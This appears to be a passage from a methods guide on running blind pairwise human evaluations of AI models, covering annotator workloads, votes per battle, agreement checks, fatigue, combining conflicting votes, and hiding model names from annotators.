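Suppose that one of the ten general annotators favors model A in 70% of decisive votes, while the other nine favor it in 50%. In an uncapped queue, that person might cast 40% of the votes. A's share would be:

0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.58

With equal workloads, the same person would cast 10% of the votes:

0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.52

With 375 decisive votes, a 58% share is clearly significant (z = 3.1) and a 52% share is not (z = 0.8). The usual test can't distinguish a mild preference shared by many annotators from a strong preference held by one annotator who cast many of the votes.

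Annotators' speeds differ enough to cause this. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), the median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest of the seven annotators to 418 seconds for the slowest. In a shared queue, the fastest would judge almost four times as many pairs an hour as the slowest. The researchers kept the votes of one very fast annotator, a professional reader whose pace was steady, after recalculating the result without each annotator in turn. In the example above, this check would reveal the problem, because A's share would drop from 58% to 50% without the one busy annotator.

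The evidence from simulated repeats is less clear. Riley and colleagues found that equal workloads made rankings more stable for German, but that very unequal ones did so for Chinese. They attribute the conflict to how the raters disagreed. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated:

| Average agreement between two raters | German | Chinese |
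|---|---|---|
| Ranking on a single document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Ranking over all the documents both rated | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The Chinese raters disagreed more about single documents, but those differences largely averaged out over a long series, so the choice of rater mattered little when one person handled nearly all of a large set. When several raters shared the set, each saw fewer documents and their disagreements averaged out less. The German raters differed more in their overall rankings, so the results of a study that used only a few of them depended more on which ones it used.

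The simulation may also have favored unequal workloads for Chinese. The documents formed two sets, each with its own three raters. If one rater handled each set, only 3 × 3 = 9 assignments were possible, so about one repeat in nine would have reused the same ratings and passed automatically.

Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, along with training and clear guidelines to reduce the noise in single ratings. Equal workloads are also the safer choice for pairwise votes. Votes on single battles are noisy, much like the Chinese ratings, so giving most of the work to two or three people might sometimes make a ranking more repeatable, but the ranking would then mostly reflect those people's preferences.

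The number of annotators matters too. The z of 2.3 for A's lead on general questions accounts for chance differences between battles, but it applies only to these ten annotators. Suppose different people's long-run scores for A have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Sampling ten people then adds a standard error of 5 / √10, or 1.6 points, to the 1.9 points from the battles. The combined standard error is about 2.5 points, which lowers the z for A's 4.5-point lead to 1.8, just short of significance. With 65 annotators, as at Cohere, the added error would be only 0.6 points.

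*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), however, found that dividing a small number of comparisons among many judges can make a ranking worse, because each judge then provides too little data to summarize their votes reliably. With plenty of comparisons, more judges improved the ranking. Simply counting votes doesn't require a summary of each judge, but checking annotators does. At Cohere, 800 battles divided among 65 people come to about 12 each, too few to show whether someone votes unusually.

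Capping each person's share of the votes is the simplest protection, although the study will take longer once the fast annotators reach the cap. If the workloads are already unequal, the team can calculate A's score for each annotator and average the ten scores. In the example, this brings A's share back to 52%, but the study would need about 38% more votes to be as precise as one with equal workloads.

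Studies should also report the largest share any one person contributed. Riley and colleagues measure balance with normalized entropy, which is 1 when everyone does the same amount and 0 when one person does everything. The example with one annotator at 40% and nine sharing the rest scores 0.86, a high score that doesn't show how much influence that person has.

### How many votes each battle gets

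With a fixed budget, the team can collect one vote on each of many battles or several votes on each of fewer. Riley and colleagues compared translation studies that had one rating per translation with studies that had two ratings per translation but half as many documents. The single ratings gave more stable rankings at every budget, in both languages.

The reason is that two votes on one battle partly repeat each other. If one response is plainly better, the second annotator will probably vote for it too, and the team learns little. Let r be the correlation between two people's votes on the same battle, with each tie counted as half a win. If a study collects K votes per battle instead of one, without raising the total number of votes, its standard error grows by a factor of:

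√(1 + (K − 1) × r)

In the hypothetical study, r is about 0.5, as the double-judged battles will show. If the team spent its 500 votes on 250 battles with two votes each, the standard error would be √1.5, or 1.22, times as large as with 500 battles and one vote each. The estimate would be only as precise as one from 333 battles with one vote each.

By the same arithmetic, if the team has money for 500 more votes, a second vote on each existing battle would shrink the standard error by 13%, but 500 votes on new prompts would shrink it by 29%. If r were zero, both would shrink it by 29%. New battles are therefore the better use of the money for estimating an average preference, as long as a new prompt costs little more than another vote.

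Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a related result for classifiers that sort items into two categories. When labels are sometimes wrong, the best way to find the more accurate of two such classifiers is to label as many items as possible once each, rather than take a majority vote on fewer items. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the result holds for large enough budgets and under particular assumptions.

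One experiment suggests that untrained workers don't need extra checking. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), paid crowd workers helped test explanations of what single neurons in a neural network respond to. For most budgets, one or two raters per input gave the lowest expected error. Which was better depended on whether the researchers also used an AI model's estimate when combining the ratings.

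### When more votes per battle are worth it

The advice changes when a study has to measure how annotators' opinions are split on each item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons of two models meant to reproduce human labels, such as whether a comment is toxic. One model drew its labels from the same distribution as the human labels, and the other added errors. The researchers looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell which model was better.

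The best number of ratings per comment depended on the scoring method. On toxic comments, comparing each model's most common label with the most common human label required 2,500 ratings and worked best with one rating per comment. Comparing the full spread of labels required only 1,000 ratings, with 120 people rating each comment. But those ratings would cover only about eight comments, too few to represent a whole website.

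Another of their simulations gives a more cautious picture. With 2,500 ratings, the better model came out ahead this often:

| Comments × ratings per comment | Scored on the most common label | Scored on the full spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 × 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 500 × 5 | 70% | 78% |
| 100 × 25 | 56% | 77% |
| 10 × 250 | 23% | 87% |

Collecting 250 ratings per comment did barely better than collecting one, even on the measure that is supposed to need many raters. The 23% figure is below 50% partly because two models can easily score the same on ten comments.

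In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty summarize this research for a general audience and say that reliable results often need more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) similarly reports that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible at the same total cost. Both recommendations aim to capture variation in human judgments. Korn and Welty favor more items when the goal is to match the majority. Neither recommendation is a reason to collect ten votes per battle if a team only wants to know which of two models people prefer on average.

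Most of these simulations also assume that each rating comes from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, instead kept track of people who rated several items. In the toxicity data, where the same people had rated a batch of 20 comments, taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures. For accuracy, one rating per comment was still best. The increase is a reason to mix annotators across all the prompts, rather than give each small group its own batch, and to expect wider error margins than a formula for independent votes gives.

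Several votes per battle are also necessary when each battle needs a trustworthy verdict of its own. *PainterBench* (2026), which tests AI models on drawing, needs a reliable creativity score for every drawing. Its designers run a pilot with 30 drawings and estimate ρ, the correlation between two people's ratings of the same drawing. To reach a reliability of 0.75, the number of raters must be at least:

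3 × (1 − ρ) / ρ

In an existing collection of drawings, ρ was 0.39, which requires five raters. *PainterBench* plans for 12 because it uses a cautious estimate from the pilot instead of the most likely value. With a correlation of 0.5, as in the hypothetical study, three votes per battle would be enough. A developer who trains a model on individual verdicts may want that many. NVIDIA collected three to five for HelpSteer3. Extra votes also make sense when prompts are scarce, as they may be in medicine.

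### How large the overlap should be

Annotators need to share enough battles to measure how often they agree. If they agree on about 60% of battles, the 95% interval is roughly 14 percentage points either way with 50 shared battles, 10 points with 100, and 7 points with 200. The general study uses 100. Using the same 100 votes on new prompts would have reduced the standard error of A's score by only about 9%, so measuring agreement is worth the small loss in precision.

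The team should pick the shared battles at random. If it shares only the difficult ones, agreement will look too low. For the same reason, when it calculates agreement, it should leave out the second opinions that the previous section recommended where an AI judge disagrees with a physician. Those votes are still useful for finding mistakes.

The shared battles should also link everyone in the pool, which can be done by rotating partners. If annotators 1 and 2 always judge the same 50 battles, and annotators 3 and 4 another 50, the results won't show whether the two pairs would agree with each other, and the other six people go unchecked.

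People's own inconsistency limits how much agreement to expect between annotators. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. They chose the same response 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The figures are rough with so few people, but they suggest that some disagreement between annotators comes from weak preferences that they might reverse on another day.

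### Limiting sessions against fatigue

Tired annotators may start repeating the same answer. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labeled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch, although one person's trend was weak. Runs of five or more identical labels also became more common in the later batches, where agreement fell most steeply. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but three people are a small sample, and the later batches may have contained more texts of one kind.

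To use this check, the team needs to know how long the runs would be by chance. If an annotator votes for A 42% of the time, for B 33%, and calls 25% ties, and the battles come in random order, the average run should be:

1 / (1 − (0.42² + 0.33² + 0.25²)) ≈ 1.5

An average of 1.9 from someone with the same mix of answers would be worth a closer look.

Annotators' times and verdicts can also reveal fatigue. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* plots each annotator's time per pair in the order they worked. *WarBias* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes about displaced people and veterans, reports how often reviewers rejected an item and how long they took, by the item's position within a session. A pairwise study can track its tie rate the same way. If the rate climbs toward the end of each session, annotators may be calling ties to finish sooner.

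None of these studies establishes a safe session length. The hypothetical team limits each session to 15 general battles, which take 45 to 75 minutes at three to five minutes each. Physicians need about eight minutes per battle by the earlier estimate, so their limit is eight battles, or about an hour.

### The assignment for the hypothetical study

The team gives most battles one vote and shares a random sample for measuring agreement:

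| | General battles | Medical battles |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 10 | 3 physicians |
| Battles with one vote | 400 | 80 |
| Shared battles | 100, with two votes each | 20, with three votes each |
| Total votes | 400 + 200 = 600 | 80 + 60 = 140 |
| Votes per person | 60 | 46 or 47 |
| Votes per person that enter the result | 50 | 33 or 34 |

It draws up the schedule as follows:

1. Shuffle the 500 general battles and deal 50 to each annotator. These votes decide the result.
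2. Pick 10 of each annotator's 50 battles at random and pass them to the other nine people, so that everyone also receives 10. These second votes only measure agreement.
3. Deal the 100 medical battles to the three physicians in the same way, then give 20 random ones to the other two physicians as well.
4. Put each person's battles in a separate random order, with the shared ones scattered among the rest, and split them into sessions.
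5. If someone skips a battle for lack of knowledge, pass it to whoever has the fewest votes so far, and count that person's vote as the first.

Only the vote scheduled first for each battle counts toward the result. If the team counted whichever vote arrived first, fast annotators would again have more influence than slow ones. Annotators shouldn't know which of their votes count, or they might take less care over the others.

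With this schedule, each annotator supplies exactly a tenth of the general result. Each also shares 20 battles with colleagues, which is enough to notice someone who votes almost at random but not someone who is only a little unusual. The figure for agreement among the physicians will also be rough. Twenty battles with three votes each give 60 pairs of votes, but those pairs overlap, so the margin of error will be between 12 and 22 percentage points either way.

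### Combining conflicting votes

Suppose the 100 shared general battles come back with these votes:

| First vote | Second: A better | Second: tie | Second: B better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better | 28 | 8 | 6 | 42 |
| Tie | 9 | 10 | 6 | 25 |
| B better | 5 | 7 | 21 | 33 |
| Total | 42 | 25 | 33 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 59 battles (kappa 0.37), and the correlation between their votes is 0.5. They vote for opposite responses in 11 battles. In the other 30, one annotator calls a tie and the other prefers a response. The team can combine the two votes on each battle in several ways.

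A majority vote between two annotators leaves all 41 disagreements unsettled. Even three people can split between A, B and a tie. Majority voting also exaggerates leads. If 60% of people prefer A on every prompt and nobody calls a tie, A wins 60% of battles with one vote each, 65% with a majority of three, and 68% with a majority of five. A win rate based on majorities therefore isn't comparable with one based on single votes, and a study shouldn't mix the two.

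Some studies use one annotator's preference when the other calls a tie. In *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2023) had people compare 16 small language models on 50 questions, for a total of 6,000 pairs of responses. Two people judged each of 2,400 pairs, and one person judged each of the other 3,600. If both annotators agreed, their answer stood. If one called a tie, the other's preference became the result, and if they preferred different responses, the pair counted as a tie. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues used the same rule in their moot-court study, except that a single "both bad" vote overrode any other vote.

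Applied to the 100 shared battles, the rule has this effect:

| Method | A wins | Ties | B wins | A's half-vote score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vote only | 42 | 25 | 33 | 54.5% |
| A tie gives way | 45 | 21 | 34 | 55.5% |
| Keep only unanimous battles | 28 | 10 | 21 | 55.9% |
| Average both votes | – | – | – | 54.5% |

At least one annotator called a tie in 40 battles, but the rule counts only 10 of these as ties. It counts the other 30 as wins, although half of the votes on them were ties. The total stays at 21 ties only because the rule also counts the 11 battles in which the annotators chose opposite responses. More than half of the reported ties are therefore battles in which nobody called a tie.

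More annotators make the loss of ties worse. If each person independently called a tie in a quarter of battles, two people would both call one in 6% of battles, and all three of three people in less than 2%. In Gao and colleagues' study, the rule applied to only 40% of the pairs, so the chance that a pair ended in a tie depended partly on how many people had seen it. This affected the ranking directly, because their version of Elo changed ratings after a win but not after a tie.

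The moot-court study published enough detail to show how many opposite votes were counted as ties under the rule. Its 684 battles ended in 455 wins, 104 "both bad" results and 125 ties, but 47 of those ties were opposite votes. The justices' real questions had 33 ties, and in 22 of them the annotators had disagreed rather than judged the real and AI questions equal.

The rule is reasonable if the annotator who chose a tie missed a difference that the other found. An annotator who notices that a recipe leaves out the oven temperature should prevail over one who didn't. But the rule also lets an annotator who guessed prevail. A team that asks for reasons can read them in the 30 battles and see which case is more common.

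Gao and colleagues also measured agreement in a way that treats ties leniently. Two annotators earned one point if they gave the same answer and half a point if exactly one of them called a tie. The average was 80%, but two people choosing at random among the three answers would average 56%.

Adjudication, the senior physician's task in the medical battles, works best when a fact can settle the matter, such as whether a drug harms the kidneys. There may be no right answer about whether a joke is funny. Adjudication is also practical here if the team adjudicates only the 11 opposite votes. The third option, keeping the spread, means recording every vote and counting a divided battle as a split result. A battle with one vote for A and one tie then gives A three-quarters of a win. This loses no information and suits training data, because a developer can train a reward model to reflect people's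 disagreement.

The hypothetical team bases its main result on first votes only, so that all 500 general battles follow the same rule, and publishes the second votes next to them. It does the same with the medical battles. The senior physician still settles opposite votes, but only some battles have a second vote that could conflict with the first. The team therefore reports A's medical score twice, once from the first votes alone and once with the senior physician's decisions replacing the first votes in the battles the physician settled.

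## Hiding which model wrote which response

The hypothetical team still has to decide what annotators will know about the two models in each battle. If the screen showed the models' names, annotators could vote for the company they trust instead of the better response. Experiments show that information about a source changes people's judgments, but few of them tested a vote between two responses, and none of those few compared two AI models.

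### What people hear about a model

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, showed 162 people in the United States a page describing an AI model before they used it. The page gave the model's supposed name, its release year, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants read an accurate description. Another third read about a stronger model from the same company, so someone using GPT-3.5 might expect GPT-5, and the rest read about a weaker one. Everyone then used the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms.

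Before the three tasks, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a scale from 1 to 7, while those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. Afterward, both groups had more realistic views, but a gap remained. The changes in their ratings depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it, and hardly at all on how good their work was.

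Each step up in the real model raised the quality score by 0.44 standard deviations, and each step up in the description raised it by 0.14. The second effect could be due to chance, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.39, so the description may have had a modest effect that the study was too small to detect.

This experiment measured people's impressions of one model, and nobody compared two responses or voted. Morabito and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the votes behind public leaderboards measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself". Their data don't support that claim about a site such as Arena, which hides model names until people have voted, but the data are a good reason to hide the names.

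The description also changed how people worked. On the acronym task, those who expected a strong model sent more messages, and shorter ones, and submitted text closer to the model's wording. If annotators write their own prompts, the organizer should hide the model names before the first prompt, because a name can affect the conversation as well as the vote.

Quality ratings can have a similar effect even without a famous name. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered 365 people in Britain two versions of a fictional model called Gregale, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both were GPT-4o mini. Of the 173 people who also saw energy labels, 68 chose the three-star version, which had the better one. Their median satisfaction was 5.33, compared with 6.00 for those who chose five stars. But people who give up performance to save energy may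 already be harder to impress with AI.

Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026), in *From Expectation to Evaluation*, avoided this problem by setting people's expectations themselves. In two experiments with a total sample of 1,260, higher expectations led to better ratings for suggestions of equal quality.

### Votes on texts labeled "human" and "AI"

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) tested how labels affect pairwise votes, using "human" and "AI" as the labels rather than model names. The study paired Wikipedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs written by people with versions by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1. Paid online workers chose the better text in each pair, with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels, and made 16,200 judgments in total.

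*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used the same three conditions with 556 people. Each person saw five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched a given literary style. One passage in each pair came from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells the same small incident in 99 styles, and the other came from GPT-4.

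| Study and task | AI text chosen, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points |
| Zhu and colleagues, summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points |
| Zhu and colleagues, persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points |
| Haverals and Martin, literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |

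A simple calculation helps to interpret these figures. Suppose a fraction f of votes go to whichever text has the "human" label, and the other voters ignore the labels. If the AI text's share without labels is p, then:

share with correct labels = (1 − f) × p

share with swapped labels = (1 − f) × p + f

The difference between the two is f. In Haverals and Martin's study, f is 13.7%, so about one vote in seven followed the label. The formula gives a p of 47.8 / 0.863, or 55.4%, almost exactly the 55.3% observed without labels. In Zhu and colleagues' study, about one vote in three followed the label, but the formula fits less well. For summaries, it gives a p of 62.5%, while the observed figure was 55.0%. This may be because the people without labels were also thinking about the source, since the researchers had asked them to guess which text a human wrote before choosing.

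In the hypothetical study, A won 56% of the decisive votes on general questions. If the team had shown the model names and one vote in seven had been based on the name alone, A's share would have been 48% if voters favored B's name and 62% if they favored A's. Basing 11% of the votes on a preference for B's name would cancel A's lead. These figures only illustrate the risk, because people may care less about which of two AI companies made a model than about whether a response came from a human or a machine.

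Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025), in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI*, found a much smaller effect. Their 846 participants chose between human and AI answers to popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow. People who saw the sources chose the human answers more often than those who didn't, by at most three percentage points, and still preferred the AI answers overall.

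Parshakov and colleagues call this shift statistically significant, but they calculated its uncertainty by grouping participants by gender, which gives too few groups for that method to be reliable. Their estimate is a logistic regression coefficient of 0.109. With 3,206 choices, the standard error should be at least 0.07 even if every choice were independent, so the shift could easily be due to chance.

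The effect of labels may depend on how much the two texts differ. A rephrased paragraph has nearly the same content as the original, so Zhu and colleagues' workers had little except the label to guide them. Answers from Quora differ from a chatbot's in content and length. If this explanation is right, showing model names biases judgments most when the responses are similar, which is when a study most needs to be accurate. But the studies also recruited different people and worded the labels differently. Haverals and Martin's labels named both Queneau and GPT-4, so some of their effect may come from Queneau's reputation as an author.

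### Real model names

No published experiment appears to have compared people's blind choices between two AI models' responses with choices made when they could see the models' real names. The size of the effect in a study like the team's is therefore unknown.

The closest evidence is a study by the market research firm Pulse Labs from when Google's chatbot was called Bard. Participants spent two or three minutes with one chatbot on its own website and rated it. They then compared unlabeled responses from pairs of chatbots. Among people who had rated GPT-4 highly, 36% preferred Bard's responses in the blind comparisons and 11% preferred GPT-4's.

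Pulse Labs offers this as evidence of how people choose when the brand is hidden, but nobody voted on the same responses with the names showing. The participants may have liked GPT-4 because it answered their own prompts well. Bard may also have won the blind comparisons among people who had no special liking for GPT-4.

Arena could provide better evidence because, besides its blind battles, it has a mode in which visitors pick two models by name and vote on their responses. Researchers could compare the named and blind votes on the same pairs of models. This would give only a rough estimate of the effect of showing names, because people who pick the models themselves may ask different questions and may already have a favorite.

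### Label experiments on AI judges

Several researchers have swapped labels on texts for AI judges, which costs little and doesn't require deceiving people. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, used real model names. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote a blog post for each of ten titles, then picked the best post for every title. Without labels, Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time. This fell to 11% with correct labels and rose to 51% when its posts were labeled "Claude". Ten titles are very few, but differences this large are unlikely to be only noise.

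A judge might react to a model's name because of that model's reputation or because the name is the judge's own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated these explanations by leaving out names. Ten models rated sets of story ideas labeled as either their own selection or another language model's. The ideas came from a fixed list, so writing style could not reveal who had chosen them. Sets labeled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7, whether or not the label was true.

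It isn't clear whether labels sway people more or less than they sway AI judges. Haverals and Martin gave 13 AI models the same task as their human participants, and swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 points, two and a half times as much as the people's. But when *Label Over Logic?* (2026) put human, AI and mixed authorship labels on otherwise identical arguments, the labels biased people's judgments of logical fallacies more than the models'. In *Label Effects* (2026), eye tracking showed that people relied heavily on source labels when deciding what to trust, and AI judges also gave the labels more attention than the content.

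The experiments on AI judges are therefore poor evidence of how much a model's name would sway the team's annotators. But they matter for the AI judge that the team uses to decide which medical battles need a second physician, so that judge should get the same unnamed responses as the physicians.

### The procedure for the hypothetical study

The team hides the models' identities as follows:

1. Give every response a random code. One person who has no contact with the annotators keeps the key, the table that links the codes to the models.
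2. Search all the responses for names and self-descriptions, and remove them or drop the battle.
3. Show both responses in the same font, width and format, and display them at the same moment.
4. Decide at random, separately for each battle, which response goes on the left.
5. Label the responses "Left" and "Right" in every battle.
6. Lock each vote and its written reason as soon as the annotator submits them.
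7. Decide which votes to exclude and settle disputes using only the codes, and then open the key.
8. Tell the annotators the models' names after the last session, if at all.

The buttons in the team's earlier instructions read "A is better" and "B is better". They should read "Left is better" and "Right is better" instead, because annotators could take A to be the same model every time, and the team itself uses those letters for the models. A fixed label, color or icon for each model would be worse, because annotators could form an opinion of "model A" in the first ten battles and apply it to the rest. File names and web addresses should not identify the model either.

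Randomizing the sides protects the result from annotators who favor one side. Suppose a tenth of decisive votes go to the left-hand response whatever it contains. A's 56% share would become 60.4% if A were always on the left and 50.4% if it were always on the right. With random sides, it would be 55.4%. This bias still moves the result slightly toward 50%, but it no longer favors either model.

The team puts A on the left in exactly 25 of each annotator's 50 battles, in random order. A separate coin toss for each battle would be good enough for the study as a whole, but about one annotator in five would see A on the same side in at least 30 battles. In the shared battles, the second annotator sees the responses with the sides swapped, because otherwise two people who both favored the left side would seem to agree about the responses. A later section explains how to check for a preference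 for one side.

Equal presentation means displaying both responses with the same software while keeping each response's own layout. If one model writes a numbered list and the other a long paragraph, annotators should see that difference. They shouldn't see raw formatting symbols in one response and formatted headings in the other. They also shouldn't see a company's own citation icons, error messages or closing notice.

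Response time can also reveal the model, since small models usually answer faster. The team collected its responses in advance, so both can appear at once. In a live study, the interface can hold back the faster response until the other is ready. Speed matters to users, but the organizer can measure and report it separately.

The organizers, like the annotators, should not know which model wrote which response. They answer questions, decide which battles are faulty, and remove careless annotators. An organizer who hopes model A will win could unintentionally favor it when doing any of these. As a precaution, Morabito and colleagues reviewed every conversation without knowing which description the participant had read, and replaced ten participants before analyzing any results. The hypothetical team's senior physician should also settle opposite votes without knowing which model wrote each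 response.

### When a response names its own model

A chatbot's statement about its own name is a poor guide to which model it is. Developers train models on text that includes many answers from other chatbots, and sometimes train one model directly on another's output. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has introduced itself as Claude, and DeepSeek's V3 has called itself ChatGPT. Some Claude models have given the name of a Chinese model when asked in Chinese. Most models rarely misidentify themselves. Some will also wrongly agree if a user asks whether they are a particular rival.

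A false name can still affect a vote. In Haverals and Martin's study, people responded about equally to correct and false labels, which moved the AI text's share by 7.5 and 6.2 points from the unlabeled result. A weak model that calls itself Claude may therefore benefit from Claude's reputation. An organizer has to search for every well-known model and company name, not just those of the two models being compared. The search should also cover phrases such as "I was trained by" and mentions of training cutoff dates, in every language used in the prompts.

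The organizer has to remove prompts such as "Who made you?" because the answer is the name that needs to be hidden. If a response mentions the name only incidentally, the organizer can replace it with "an AI model" or "my developer" and keep the comparison. If the user asked the model to compare ChatGPT and Gemini, those names are part of the answer and should stay.

Replacing names is usually better than dropping battles, since models may name themselves more often in some kinds of responses than in others. Suppose B mentions its developer whenever it refuses a request, and A won 10 of the team's battles because B refused. Dropping those battles would lower A's half-vote score from 54.5% to 53.6% and hide one of B's faults. The team should write its rules before voting starts and report how many responses it changed and how many battles it dropped.

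In a live arena, a visitor can ask a model its name during a battle. The organizer can't edit the answer afterward, so the safest course is to leave the vote from that battle out of the ranking.

### Arena's rules on anonymity

Arena counts only votes cast before it reveals the names. It also draws new models after each vote, even if the visitor stays in the same chat, so nobody continues a blind battle with models they have just identified. When visitors choose the models by name, Arena keeps their votes for research but leaves them out of the public ranking.

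Revealing the models' names after each vote makes sense for volunteers, who may take part partly out of curiosity. But it also lets regular visitors learn how each model writes, which may help them recognize it later. A team that pays its annotators doesn't need to take this risk and can wait until the study ends to reveal the names.

Companies can also test unreleased models on the site without revealing what they are. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets the rules for these tests. Each model gets its own anonymous label, and at least one of the two models in every battle must be publicly available. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes unless the company withdraws the model first, and shares the results privately with the company.

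Hiding model names keeps a maker's reputation from influencing votes on its new model, but it also lets a company test several variants and release the one that scores best. The best score will tend to be partly luck. If a company tested ten equally good variants against evenly matched opponents, with 1,000 decisive votes each, the top one would score about 17 Elo points above its true strength on average.

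If Arena tested a model anonymously before its release, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in after the release. The luck in the earlier votes doesn't affect the new ones, so the new votes reduce the exaggeration. They would remove it completely only if Arena stopped counting the earlier votes.

### The objection that users know which product they use

People usually know which chatbot they are using, and the experiments with misdescribed models suggest that this knowledge affects how satisfied they are. A company that wants to predict satisfaction or sales could reasonably object that blind votes are collected under conditions its customers never experience.

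The objection is sound for that purpose. But when voters can see the model names, their votes combine an opinion of the response with an opinion of the company, and nobody can separate the two afterward. One bad news story may change the company's reputation while the model stays the same. A blind result still describes the responses after such a change, at least for similar prompts and users.

When comparisons are used for training, the influence of model names is an error. If annotators preferred one company's responses because of the company's name, a reward model would learn to favor whatever those responses had in common, such as their tone.

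The objection doesn't apply to the hypothetical team. Its assistant will have its own name, and users won't see whether A or B wrote the answers, so blind votes are closer to real use than votes cast with the model names shown.

A company that sells its model under a well-known name can measure both effects. It would run the blind study first, and then show the names to a second group of people chosen at random from the same pool. The second group has to be different people, because annotators can't forget names they have seen. With the same error rates as in the earlier planning rule, and shares near 50%, the number of votes needed is:

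decisive votes per group ≈ 5.25 / difference²

Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between the groups requires 2,100 decisive votes in each. Swapping the names for one group makes the effect easier to detect. In Haverals and Martin's study, the difference between hidden and correct labels was 7.5 points, which would take about 930 votes per group to detect. The difference between correct and swapped labels was 13.7 points, which would take 280. But swapping the names deceives people, so the organizer has to tell them afterward, as Morabito and colleagues did.

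When the names can't be hidden, as when customers give ratings inside a product, Morabito and colleagues suggest asking people what they expect from the model and adjusting for their answers. This can correct only for expectations the questions capture, so hiding the names is simpler and more reliable when people compare two responses. Hiding the names works fully only if annotators can't recognize a model by its style.

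## What annotators can still tell when names are hidden

Suppose model A tends to open with "Certainly!" and put its key points in bold, while model B starts with the answer and uses plain lists. One annotator in the hypothetical study might recognize A's style and vote based on its maker's reputation. Another might just like bold text, without wondering which model wrote it. Removing the names and randomizing the order would not prevent either problem. The two problems need different remedies, because a taste for bold text would affect the votes even if nobody could recognize a model.

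### How well software tells models apart

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on 1,000 others. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. When choosing between only two of the models, it was right at least 97.2% of the time.

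Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Between two sizes, it ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%, depending on the pair. Recognition is therefore less of a concern when a study compares two versions of one model than when it compares models from two companies.

To find out which features matter, the researchers altered the responses and trained new classifiers on the results:

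| What the classifier saw | Accuracy with five models |
|---|---|
| The full response | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

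Word choice alone identifies most responses. ChatGPT favored "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favored "based on" and "according to". The classifier was about 50% accurate when given only the first word or word fragment. Accuracy stayed above 90% even after paraphrasing changed many of the words, so the models' responses must also differ in content. For example, ChatGPT tended to explain at length, while Claude tended to keep to the main points.

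Those models date from 2024, and newer ones can do this without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five models stories, news articles and opinion pieces and asked who had written each one, without providing examples or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts from eight other developers. It named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

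Some of the errors were systematic. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. The same mistake could mislead annotators much as a false model name would.

### Whether people can do it too

These results are weak evidence about annotators. Sun and colleagues' classifier was trained on 50,000 labeled responses, while an annotator who never learns the names gets no labeled examples from the study and has to rely on experience with chatbots elsewhere. With ten training examples, a classifier telling apart four small models was right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

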